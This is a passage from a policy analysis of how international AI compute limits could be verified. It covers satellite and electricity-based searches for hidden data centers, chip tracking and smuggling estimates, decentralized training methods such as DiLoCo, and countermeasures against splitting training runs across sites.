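A declared site can also contain undeclared chips. Baker and colleagues suggest checking that a data center has no hidden rooms where an operator could keep a second cluster. The best time to do this is during construction, when inspectors can see the walls and cables going in. A state that builds the facility itself has the plans, but foreign inspectors would still want to do the same check.

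Nvidia's visits to its customers offer a small precedent for inspecting private sites abroad. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, while Nvidia had cataloged the equivalent of about 86,000 across the company's sites. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling, treats it as uncertain whether any of the missing 50,000 went to China. The case illustrates how inspectors can detect missing chips by comparing a site count with delivery records. Without the import figure, Nvidia's count would have looked complete.

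### Searching from above

Investigators looking for undeclared sites start with any clues they can get. Epoch AI uses news reports, company announcements, social media posts and older databases, then looks for the site in satellite images. Investigators can tell an AI data center from a warehouse or factory by its combination of cooling units outside or on the roof, a row of backup generators, and a nearby electrical substation. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI's researchers searched satellite images of the county, found a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognized the buildings as similar to those at an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana.

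Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had located facilities housing 15 percent of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. (The count appears to be in H100-equivalents, since Epoch AI's estimates in that unit give almost the same totals.) 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* dates the 15 percent figure to November 2025, so coverage roughly tripled in a year. Coverage mainly reflects how much a small team has cataloged. Epoch AI starts with the largest sites, concentrates on the United States, and mostly leaves out data centers that opened before 2024. An intelligence agency with its own satellites would presumably find more.

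But nearly all the sites in the catalog belong to companies that weren't trying to hide them. Many of the details came from permits and company statements, which a secret project would not publish. Even some ordinary sites are hard to recognize. Amazon's standard data center has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet it can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium AI chips, although Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips get hotter.

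In a more direct test, Joshua Clymer built a program in 2025 to recognize data centers in satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it found every site in its sample with more than 10 megawatts of power and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the program may work somewhat below the usual cutoff. A search of a whole country would also need a very low rate of false alarms. If the program wrongly flagged one building in a thousand, a search of a million buildings would send inspectors to a thousand that weren't data centers.

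Koopmanschap and Barten explain that large data centers are easier to detect because of the cooling equipment they need. Ten thousand H100s need about 10 megawatts and would fit in a building of roughly 2,000 square meters. To remove that much heat, the operator would probably install an array of tall cooling towers or a large water-cooled plant. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones. That 3 percent is still a lot of buildings, but few of them would have towers on this scale.

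A data center with a thousand H100s can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A hundred H100s fit in a twelve-meter container with an ordinary air conditioner. Drones could photograph these sites in much finer detail, but the photographs would show the same ordinary equipment, and a government can refuse to allow the flights. Infrared images have a similar limitation, because a supermarket's cooling system also gives off heat.

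The two authors conclude that facilities nobody is trying to hide are mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and much harder to detect below that size. They think hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out, though one at the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

They caution that the cutoff rests on a single open-source analysis, which shows that detection works at that scale but doesn't establish the smallest site a determined search could find. They also say that active concealment needs much more research. Their analysis covers only specialized AI chips, not consumer graphics cards or ordinary processors, and it doesn't consider how the United States and China would check each other's searches.

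### Electricity and paper trails

Investigators can also use electricity records to look for undeclared data centers. Most commercial buildings use much less power at night, while a data center's demand stays high and fairly flat around the clock. A utility could search its records for customers with this pattern and give inspectors a list.

The list of large sites would be short enough for inspectors to visit them all. One estimate in Koopmanschap and Barten is that the world had 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts in 2023, which is probably an undercount. For sites above 0.1 megawatts, the estimate is 10,000 to 30,000 data centers, and millions of other businesses have similar electricity bills.

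Owners could still hide large sites among other industries that run day and night. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 American cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, an average of 75 megawatts each. A mine that size could power roughly 75,000 H100s, and its electricity record might look much the same if the owner replaced the mining machines with AI chips. Inspectors would have to go inside, or notice that the owner had bought fast network equipment that miners don't need.

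A state could also avoid drawing power from the grid. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts and notes that reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts. A government with naval reactors could therefore power a large cluster without a utility seeing the demand. It would still have to get rid of the heat, build the site and keep the workers quiet. Instruments that detect underground construction may not distinguish a data center from a tunnel or bunker.

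Records and people are more useful than cameras here. A data center needs many specialized components besides chips, so Baker and colleagues suggest asking suppliers who has been buying them. Wasil and colleagues suggest customs records, which could reveal shipments of parts to places with no declared facility. A whistleblower could identify a site that looks like a warehouse. All of these sources provide less information about smaller sites, which need fewer suppliers and employ fewer people who might talk.

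Sales figures can put a limit on how many chips are missing. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Another 1.12 million belonged to Chinese customers, and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Investigators could probably trace many of those too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. Koopmanschap and Barten use this figure as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

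The bound is less certain than it sounds, because "traced" here means that somebody estimated each company's purchases, not that anyone followed individual chips to a building. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip owners starts from Nvidia's statement that its four or five biggest customers account for about half of its data center revenue, divides that half among them using analysts' estimates, and adjusts the result using the companies' capital spending. A cheating government could also move chips to a secret site from a company whose purchases are well known, without changing the ownership figures.

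### What a hidden site could train

Whether a hidden site matters depends on how long it would take to break the rule. The table shows this time for larger clusters. Like the earlier 16-chip example, it assumes 8-bit operations at 50 percent utilization, or about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for each H100-equivalent.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power, with H100s | Signs visible from above | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP |
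|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 to 130 MW | Very large cooling plant, substation | 3 hours | 12 days | 117 days |
| 10,000 | 10 to 13 MW | Cooling towers out of proportion to the building | 28 hours | 117 days | 3.2 years |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Chillers like a hotel's | 12 days | 3.2 years | 32 years |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | An ordinary air conditioner | 117 days | 32 years | 320 years |

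To exceed a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP within four months, a cheat would need about 100,000 H100-equivalents in one place. Satellites, electricity records and informants would probably reveal such a site, but might not. A cheat willing to take a year would need only 32,000.

At 10²⁶ FLOP, the same four-month run fits in a site of 10,000 chips, the size at which detection starts to fail. At MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, the hidden site could be a shipping container. Satellite photography could not make that limit enforceable, so a government that chose it would have to track chips from the day they left the factory.

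The threshold therefore also determines what kind of agency a government has to build. To enforce a high threshold, the agency needs analysts, satellites and a few hundred site visits, while a low threshold requires it to track millions of chips and would affect many owners who have never thought of training a frontier model.

### Tracking chips from the factory

Very few companies handle the early stages of AI chip production. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC dominates both the manufacture of the processors and the packaging step that joins each processor to its memory. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the high-bandwidth memory.

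The proposed tracking system would record each new chip when it is made and follow it through testing, packaging and installation in a monitored facility. Authorities would normally refuse to let chips or chip-making equipment leave the regime, and would stop production at any factory whose output they couldn't track. Inspectors could also check one company's figures against another's. Each type of AI chip needs a fixed number of memory stacks, for example, so if the memory makers had shipped enough for a million chips and the packaging plants reported 900,000, inspectors would look for the difference.

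A low compute limit makes satellite detection ineffective but not chip tracking, which works the same way for one chip as for a million. Smaller thefts would matter more under a low limit, since a thief would need fewer chips, but inspectors wouldn't have to recognize a disguised building. The two authors expect tracking to be technically sufficient today because, in the worst case, governments could stop all AI chip production, but they don't analyze whether any government would be willing to.

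Hosting would simplify the last step of tracking chips. If new chips went straight from the packaging and server assembly plants to state facilities, the host could sign for every serial number on delivery and notice any chip that failed to arrive. Private data centers under inspection could do the same, but there would be more recipients to check.

#### The weak point between factory and data center

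American export controls are a partial trial of chip tracking, and smugglers have evaded them on a large scale. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into the country by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate equals about 3 percent of the world's AI computing capacity and roughly a third of China's.

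The estimate combines two methods. One counts the chips reported in indictments and press investigations as having left legitimate channels, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusts for false or exaggerated allegations and for undetected smuggling. The other multiplies the number of sellers on China's gray market by the amount each seems to sell. The two methods give similar results, 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents, but both involve a lot of guesswork. In the first, the share of smuggling that investigators detect could be from 10 to 80 percent. Epoch AI based its middle value of about 25 percent partly on detection rates for tax evasion.

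In the largest case in the count, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia servers to a front company that was passing them on to China. If the allegation is true, the chips went missing after leaving the factory and before reaching a data center. Chip makers typically record a sale when they deliver to a server maker, so their sales figures are little help in tracing where the chips end up.

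A treaty's tracking system could do better than export controls, which never required an inspector to see each chip installed. Reselling smuggled chips is also legal inside China. If both governments wanted to enforce a treaty, a buyer in Shenzhen would be breaking Chinese law too, and Chinese inspectors would be looking for the same serial numbers. Similar smuggling is a risk for any scheme that tracks chips only on paper or that only one government enforces.

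China also makes its own AI chips. In 2025 Huawei overtook Nvidia as the country's leading source of AI computing power, at least in rated speed, according to Epoch AI. American and Taiwanese inspectors can't track those chips by watching TSMC. They would need access to Chinese factories, which China would presumably grant only if its own inspectors could visit TSMC's. Koopmanschap and Barten think a factory making frontier AI chips today would be too large and complex to keep secret. A more immediate concern is that known factories could supply secret customers.

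#### Chips that have already left

Tracking chips from the factory would miss the 20 million H100-equivalents that companies had already received by the end of 2025. Governments would have to find those through declarations, records and searches when the agreement began. If no new chips went untracked after that, the hidden stock could only shrink as chips broke.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposed an agreement of this kind between the United States and China in a scenario called Plan A. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor to the scenario, reports the group's estimate that the two countries could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips. Most are in data centers too big to hide, and the countries would trace the rest through customer records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC.

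The remaining 1.5 percent would be far more compute in the United States than in China. China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, counting smuggled chips, so 1.5 percent would be 30,000. If gathered in one place, these could do a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 39 days. The five big American companies owned about 14 million, and 1.5 percent of that is around 215,000, enough for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in less than two months. China would therefore have good reason to ask for a stricter search of the American stock.

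The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project using the missing chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves. This is compatible with the numbers above, because breaking a limit on one training run is much easier than overtaking the rest of the world in AI research, which takes a great many experiments. But *Additional research for Plan A* says that members of the team had different intuitions about secret projects and remain substantially uncertain. If a single run of 10²⁶ FLOP could produce a catastrophically dangerous model, the long delay before an intelligence explosion would offer little protection.

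Delay makes the initial search harder. If private capacity keeps growing 2.7-fold a year, the rate mentioned earlier, each year will add about 1.7 times as much computing as existed at its start. If governments began recording serial numbers at the factory now, without waiting for a treaty, most of the chips in use two years from now would already be on record. This is one of the easier steps available because it wouldn't require anyone to accept a limit on training.

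### As training needs less compute

All of this assumes that dangerous training will keep needing the same amount of compute. As better algorithms reduce that amount, an agreement has to lower its compute limit to keep preventing the same abilities, which means searching for smaller sites.

Estimates of how fast algorithms improve vary widely. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given performance at predicting text had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. The next table applies that range to a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today, using the chip speeds above.

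| Compute needed halves every | Compute for the same model after three years | H100-equivalents to train it in 117 days |
|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP | About 1,700 |
| 8 months | 4.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP | About 440 |
| 5 months | 6.8 × 10²³ FLOP | About 70 |

Today the job would take 10,000 H100-equivalents, in a building that satellites can probably find. In three years it might take a facility the size of a hotel's plant room or a shipping container. Even at the slowest of the three rates, the facility would be well below the size at which physical detection works.

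The calculation could be wrong in either direction. Ho's data end in 2023 and measure text prediction, whereas recent gains have come increasingly from reinforcement learning. Nobody knows whether the compute needed for a dangerous skill such as hacking falls at the same rate as for text prediction. Some improvements may work only on very large runs, and those wouldn't help a small hidden site. A secret project would also have to know the new methods. It could read published research, but it might have too few chips to discover much by itself.

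As chips improve, hidden sites can be even smaller for the same computing power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts the improvement in performance per watt at a factor of about 1.6 a year. After three years at that rate, a 10-megawatt site would hold the equivalent of about 41,000 H100s. If chip tracking kept new chips away from secret projects, those projects would have to use old hardware and could benefit only from better algorithms.

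Tracking would eventually get harder too. Koopmanschap and Barten expect more training to become possible on consumer graphics cards, which their tracking system leaves out and which people already own in huge numbers. A lower limit would bring more owners into the regime, and inspecting them all would cost more. *Introducing Plan A* accepts that agreements of this kind become impossible once a university's computers can train a dangerous model, and proposes using the time before then, perhaps a few decades, to learn how to make advanced AI safe.

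## Keeping track of training spread over many sites

The training times in the previous section assume that each hidden site works alone. A thousand H100s would need 32 years for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, so a thousand such groups look harmless as long as they can't work together. Since 2023, researchers have found ways to train one model across distant groups of chips, using connections far slower than those inside a data center.

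How much this matters for oversight depends on the number of sites and who controls them. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) distinguish two cases that people often confuse. In distributed training, one organization directs a run across several distant data centers, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. In decentralized training, many contributors pool their chips and no single organization is in charge. The startup Prime Intellect came close to this with INTELLECT-1, a model it trained on chips from contributors on several continents.

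The researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argue in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* that distributed training is a modest problem for a regulator, because a company that links five large campuses can declare all five, and each is still too big to hide. Only around a dozen companies own data centers that could supply enough computing for a frontier model, even across several locations, and laying long-distance cables between them requires large construction projects. Microsoft alone has signed deals worth more than $10 billion with fiber companies, according to Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis.

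Developers would spread a training run over many sites mainly to get enough electricity. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites spanning thousands of kilometers, though Epoch AI expects developers to build multi-gigawatt sites first.

Decentralized training is a more serious threat, because thousands of small sites could together train a frontier model, while the case for hosting assumes that only a large, visible site can.

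### Why the sites have to exchange updates

The usual way to spread a run across sites is data parallelism. Each site keeps a full copy of the model and trains it on a different share of the data, so each computes a different update to the weights. At every step, the sites average their updates and apply the average to every copy, which keeps the copies identical. Without this averaging, the run would produce several separate models, each trained on a fraction of the data.

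A correction contains one number for every parameter, so at two bytes per number, an uncompressed correction for a model with 100 billion parameters is 200 gigabytes. A 400-gigabit-per-second link, like the one on each chip in Lux, can send that in 4 seconds, while a 100-megabit-per-second connection, which many homes have, takes 4.4 hours.

Suppose the run takes 100,000 steps. Sending one copy after every step would take 4.6 days in total on the fast link and about 51 years on the slow one. If the sites exchanged updates only once every 500 steps, there would be 200 transfers instead of 100,000, and the slow link would need 37 days. (A real exchange moves data in both directions and among several sites, so these are minimum figures.)

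Distance also adds a small delay. Light takes about 20 milliseconds to cross 4,000 kilometers of fiber, which slows training if chips exchange data many times a second but is negligible if they exchange it once an hour.

### From DiLoCo to Decoupled DiLoCo

Exchanging updates every 500 steps is the idea behind DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication" training, which Arthur Douillard and colleagues published in 2023. It works in rounds:

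1. Every site starts with the same weights.
2. Each site trains alone, for up to 500 steps, on its own data.
3. Each site works out how far its weights have moved since the round began.
4. The sites average these changes, use the average to update the shared model, and begin again.

The resulting model differs from one trained the ordinary way because the copies drift apart during each round. Douillard's group found only a small loss of performance with rounds of 500 steps, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). The loss grows with the number of sites. Going from one site to eight is like losing a third of the compute. By simple extrapolation, 10,000 sites would need about six times as much compute as one data center to train an equally good model, while the same rule gives only 1.3 times as much for four sites.

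An open-source version, *OpenDiLoCo* (2024), soon followed. In its intercontinental test, four groups of chips worked for about 67 minutes at a time without communicating with each other.

For large models, though, exchanging updates less often isn't enough. *DiLoCoX* (Qi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) considers three clusters training a model with 100 billion parameters, at four bytes each. One round of averaging moves about 533 gigabytes between the clusters, which takes 1.18 hours at one gigabit per second. If each step takes a second, the 500 steps between rounds last about eight minutes, so the chips would spend most of their time waiting. The paper's system shortens the wait by compressing the updates and by averaging the last round's changes while the chips work on the next round.

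*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) used a compression method that divides the update into blocks of about 4,000 numbers and sends only the 64 largest changes in each, in rounded form. This shrinks the update more than 146-fold compared with sending every number at four bytes. Each site adds whatever it didn't send to the next round, so a small change that keeps pointing in the same direction is eventually sent. With this method, the 4.4-hour transfer in the example above would take less than four minutes.

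These methods still made every site wait for the slowest one at the end of a round. Google DeepMind's latest version, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026), removes most of that waiting by letting each group of chips train at its own pace and merging the updates as they arrive. Google DeepMind used it to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, more than 20 times faster than with conventional methods. In a simulation with eight data centers, the new method needed 0.84 gigabits per second, compared with 198 for ordinary data parallelism. In real training runs, models averaged 64.1 percent on a set of benchmarks with the new method and 64.4 percent with the conventional one.

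This is good evidence that a large company can spread a training run over a few of its own sites with little loss of quality. It is weaker evidence that a run could be spread over thousands of sites with different owners, and 12 billion parameters is small for a frontier model.

### The largest decentralized models so far

Lidin and colleagues' Covenant-72B, from March 2026, is the most convincing decentralized model to date. Anyone with suitable hardware could contribute without approval, and a blockchain network rewarded those whose updates improved the model. The table compares it with two earlier decentralized models and two models trained in ordinary clusters. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores 25 percent. The FLOP figures assume six operations per parameter per token.

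| Model | Training | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Internet, approved contributors | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 32.7% |
| Consilience | Internet, approved contributors | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | Internet, open to anyone | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 67.1% |
| K2 | One cluster | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.5 × 10²³ | 65.5% |
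| Llama 2 70B | One cluster | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²³ | 65.6% |

Covenant-72B roughly matches Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, though it did slightly worse on some tests, such as common-sense sentence completion. Lidin and colleagues caution that the comparison isn't fully controlled, since the models learned from different data. Even so, the result is good evidence that training over the internet can produce more than toy models.

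Covenant-72B is still far from the frontier. The ninety-day Colossus run from the first section would use about 1,300 times as much compute. Covenant-72B used about half the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in MIRI's ban, so it would be legal, although its developers would have had to declare it.

In a press release, the blockchain company 0G Labs (2026) disputes the record, pointing out that DiLoCoX, which it developed with China Mobile, had already trained a model with 107 billion parameters in July 2025. Parameter counts alone don't show which run was larger, because compute also depends on the amount of training data. The company says it has begun retraining the model in public and will release the weights and benchmark results, which would let outsiders judge its quality.

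Another 2026 run was much smaller but mostly used consumer graphics cards. *Agora* (2026), by the startup Pluralis Research, reports training a model with 8.6 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, or about 2.6 × 10²² FLOP. It took 40 days on 330 contributed machines, which joined and left throughout. Per unit of computing power, they processed 63 percent as many tokens as a cluster of H100s would have. Most of the tracking schemes in the previous section don't cover consumer cards, so this may prove to be the more important experiment, even though the model is unremarkable.

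Epoch AI found in December 2025 that the compute used in decentralized training runs had been growing about 20-fold a year, against fivefold for frontier models. If both trends continued, decentralized runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI thinks training at the frontier over the internet is probably technically feasible, but doubts that decentralized projects will gather enough chips this decade. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, reached a speed at which a hundred-day run would total about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The equipment behind Bitcoin is worth around $30 billion, and the same money spent on AI chips could support a run of about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

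Ege Erdil, also of Epoch AI, was more pessimistic about the technology. He told Transformer that frontier training on a network of ordinary computers was almost impossible, though he was less sure about reinforcement learning, which needs fewer exchanges between machines. Prime Intellect has already used more than 800 contributed machines to generate attempts for INTELLECT-2, a reasoning model. Kryś and colleagues cite tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it started from, though the decentralized method may not be the cause.

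### When several states host one run

Governments that want to host frontier training could use the same methods to link several medium-sized sites, perhaps with their neighbors' help, instead of building one enormous site.

*Pooling Europe's compute* (Andersson Lipcsey and Negele, 2026), a RAND study, examines multi-site training in Europe. It estimates that Europe had about 123,000 H100-equivalents at the beginning of 2026, in clusters each too small for frontier work, compared with roughly 1.4 million in the United States. The American figure is a tenth of what Epoch AI estimates five American companies owned worldwide, so RAND must be counting much more narrowly, and the ratio is probably more useful than the totals. At 50 percent utilization in 8-bit arithmetic, all of Europe's chips together could do a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about 95 days, not counting any efficiency lost to the distance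 between sites.

Pooling would also make power easier to secure, because utilities are more willing to promise it to several smaller sites than to one giant one. More countries would get a share of the benefits, which should make agreement easier. Pooling wouldn't increase the total number of chips, however. Counting confirmed and likely projects, Andersson Lipcsey and Negele expect Europe to have 3.2 million H100-equivalents in 2030 and the United States at least 19.4 million.

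There have been early attempts at cross-border training. AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry expands sovereign artificial intelligence network to Vietnam and India* (2026) describes two demonstrations across four sites. One demonstration linked India's BharatGen with Monash University in Australia. Each institution's data stayed in its own country.

#### Monitoring a shared run

A training run shared between sites is harder to monitor because no single host sees all of it. If four sites each contribute 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the total is 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That is above the limits that Miotti and Aguirre propose, but the meter at each site would stay well below them. The declaration would have to name every site, and one body would have to add up the sites' records, using the same rules for precision and utilization for all of them.

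Training in rounds could make some auditing easier. Each site starts a round from a known set of weights, works alone on known data and then sends out one update. Inspectors at one site could therefore re-run a sample of its work without needing anything from the others. If the sites merge updates as they arrive, as in Decoupled DiLoCo, inspectors would also need a record of the arrival order.

Hosts could also require each update to be signed by a declared site. They would compare the hashes of sent and received updates, and an update with no declared sender would suggest an undeclared participant. Traffic volume would be a poorer guide, since less than a gigabit per second is unremarkable for a large data center.

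#### Pausing a shared run

Pausing a run is the bigger difficulty. When Douillard's team deliberately knocked out entire groups of chips, training continued, and the chips rejoined the run when they came back. Engineers value this because hardware fails often, but it also means that a host who cuts the power at one of four equal sites may only slow the run by a quarter.

An order to stop the run has to reach every site. That is simple if one developer coordinates the work and one government licenses the developer. Four host governments would have to agree beforehand whether any one of them can stop the whole run. A government with that power can hold up the others' investment, but without it, the run can continue over the objection of the country that has just noticed something alarming. As a compromise, any host could impose a short pause, and a majority would have to agree to extend it.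 The hosts could enforce the pause between rounds by refusing to merge updates, although each site could still carry on training by itself.

Each site also has a complete copy of the model. This weakens the safeguard in Forethought's plan that divides the encrypted weights among governments, and a thief would need to break into only the least secure site. The alternative is to give each site only some of the model's layers. Pluralis trained its model that way, partly so that small machines could take part. An international project might do the same so that no government has the whole model, but the sites would then have to exchange data continually. Losing one site could also stop the whole training run, though this might help a project that wants to be able to pause training reliably.

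In a fully decentralized run, there may be nobody who can be ordered to stop it. Kryś and colleagues describe networks in which machines coordinate directly with each other and replace any that fail, and they warn that such a network might have no off switch. No network had reached that point when they wrote in 2025. Covenant-72B hadn't either, since its participants exchanged updates through one company's storage service and a validator program chose which updates to include. A court could probably have interrupted that run with one or two orders, but a later project could be designed without those weak points.

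### Splitting a run to stay below a threshold

A developer can also divide a run to avoid oversight, which Kryś and colleagues call compute structuring. The name comes from banking, where "structuring" means breaking a large payment into smaller ones to avoid a reporting requirement. Suppose cloud companies must report any customer who uses more than 10²⁵ FLOP for training. A developer that used 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP at each of three companies would exceed the threshold with a total of 1.2 × 10²⁵, but none of the companies would have to report it.

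Training spread over many sites is fairly easy to outlaw but hard to detect. The EU's threshold applies to the compute used to train a model, however many buildings it came from. MIRI's draft treats chips that are networked to work together as one cluster, wherever they are.

Cloud companies already have much of the necessary information. Ansari rates their billing and usage records as the most readily available form of monitoring, because they show how many chips a customer used, of what type and for how long. Under one proposal he describes, companies would keep a running total of each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of the legal threshold, without looking at the customer's code or data. He also favors bank-style identity checks, including checks on who really owns the customer.

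All this works within one cloud provider. Software that recognizes AI training from usage patterns has reached 95 percent accuracy with cooperative customers, but it is less accurate when a run is spread across providers. A government would therefore need to combine providers' records, perhaps through a clearing house that received only customers' identities and chip-hours. Even a complete set of cloud records would leave out chips that developers own, and a customer could still rent chips in a country that doesn't take part.

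A host is in a similar position to those cloud companies. It knows exactly what its own tenant has used but nothing about the tenant's other accounts. It could require the tenant to list those accounts as a condition of the license, and a clearing house would let it check the list.

### Countermeasures against illicit distributed runs

MIRI's treaty is a hard test for these rules because its limits are so low. It allows people to keep up to 16 H100s without registering them, on the assumption that such small clusters could not usefully work together over ordinary internet connections.

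That assumption has not held up well. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) concludes that a determined and well-funded developer could exceed every compute threshold now in force or proposed without using any site large enough to require registration. Rahman works at MIRI, so he was looking for a weakness in his own institute's proposal. He used a simulator fitted to experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model. He considers the exact figures above 10²⁶ FLOP very uncertain but is more confident of the general point.

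Rahman also rated six possible countermeasures. The last column of this table adds what a host could contribute.

| Countermeasure | Against a private group | Against a state | Burden on others | What hosting adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low | A reliable count of the chips in its halls |
| Whistleblower program | High | Low | Very low | Little |
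| Memory limit | Medium | Medium | Low | Somewhere to put chips that exceed the limit |
| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium | Low | Fewer declared sites to visit, leaving more time for suspected ones |
| Caps on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme | Nothing |
| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium | Full records, but only for its own sites |

Rahman rejects the last two. A cap would work only if governments cut household internet speeds far below today's levels. Monitoring fails because nearly all traffic is encrypted and the amounts of data involved are no longer unusual.

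#### A memory limit

MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) announced the memory limit as an amendment to MIRI's draft, which originally defined a cluster by computing speed alone. Memory matters because each site in a data-parallel run has to hold a full copy of the model and the training algorithm's records. The 14-terabyte checkpoint in the section on pausing works out at 14 bytes per parameter. At that rate, the 1,280 gigabytes in 16 H100s can hold a model of about 91 billion parameters. Rahman gets the same figure, down from about 240 billion when only speed was limited.

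An evader who respects the limit can train a smaller model for longer, which gives less and less improvement for the same compute, or split a large model between sites, which requires much more communication. MIRI and Rahman both estimate that an evader would need about five times as many sites. MIRI says the change nearly doubles the cost of a secret frontier-scale run, while Rahman estimates in the full paper that it adds roughly 50 percent for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. A state or a rich company could pay either, so the extra sites are probably the more useful effect, because each one is another place where something can go wrong for the evader.

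Rahman expects the limit to affect few honest owners, because a standard eight-chip H100 server has only 640 gigabytes of memory. But newer servers are faster and have far more memory. At the conversion rate used earlier for Solstice, eight Blackwell chips equal about 20 H100s, so the owner of one ordinary server would now have to register it. The drafters would have to choose between raising the limits, which would make evasion easier, and registering many more owners every year.

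Covenant-72B, the largest open decentralized training run to date, was less dispersed than "decentralized" suggests. Each participant was expected to have at least eight Blackwell B200s, enough that MIRI's treaty would have required all of them to register.

#### Chip tracking

Tracking chips from the factory, as described in the previous section, works particularly well against scattered training because scattering wastes compute. If a run over thousands of sites needs four to six times as much compute as one in a single building, the evader has to obtain four to six times as many untracked chips or wait that much longer. The AI Futures Project's estimate would leave about 30,000 H100-equivalents unaccounted for in China, enough to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 39 days at a single site. Scattering them would lengthen the run to between five and eight months, which would make evasion harder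 but not impossible.

Future chips could help by proving where they are. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with its secret key and replies. Signals in fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within two milliseconds must come from less than 200 kilometers away. Several servers in different places could narrow down the chip's location. If a large number of chips stopped replying, the authorities would know something was wrong, even if they couldn't say where.

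Chips could also require a license that expires unless the authority renews it. A related proposal would let chips use fast links only with an approved set of other chips. Rahman thinks this would block distributed training, but it seems unlikely to do much against training methods designed for slow links.

None of these features exists on today's chips, and engineers can add them to older chips only if the right firmware is already there. Google DeepMind has shown that a single training run can combine different generations of chips without losing quality. Someone with a legal stock of new, tracked chips could therefore supplement it with old, untracked ones.

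#### Financial records

Banks and tax authorities have long dealt with people who split transactions to avoid attention, and Rahman suggests applying the same methods to chips. Investigators would look for related buyers, repeated purchases just below a reporting limit, and companies whose spending on servers doesn't fit their business. They could then audit the organizations they suspected.

This works best for big runs. By the previous section's estimate, 32,000 H100-equivalents could do a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in a year. At $30,000 each, the chips alone would cost almost $1 billion, and several times that if the run was scattered. In a market economy, a private group would struggle to spend so much without leaving a trail, though a government can pay from a secret budget. At MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundred chips costing $3 million would be enough, and many legitimate businesses spend that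 much on computers.

#### Whistleblowers and inspections

Every site needs people to install and repair its equipment, so a scattered operation needs many more workers than a single guarded building, which can manage with a small, carefully chosen team. MIRI expects a secret frontier-scale network to involve tens of thousands of sites and thinks it impossible to guarantee that no technician would reveal it.

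A simple calculation supports this up to a point. If each person has a one in a thousand chance of reporting the project in a given year, a team of 100 has about a 10 percent chance of exposure that year, and a workforce of 5,000 has a 99 percent chance. But a technician who looks after a few servers may not know what they are for, so many of those 5,000 would have nothing to report. A run just above a low threshold would also need far fewer people.

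Rewards could make people more likely to report unauthorized training runs. According to Rahman, the US Senate has passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would pay people who report illegal chip exports and let them stay anonymous. He would like a similar program for unauthorized training runs, though it would have trouble reaching people who work for a foreign government.

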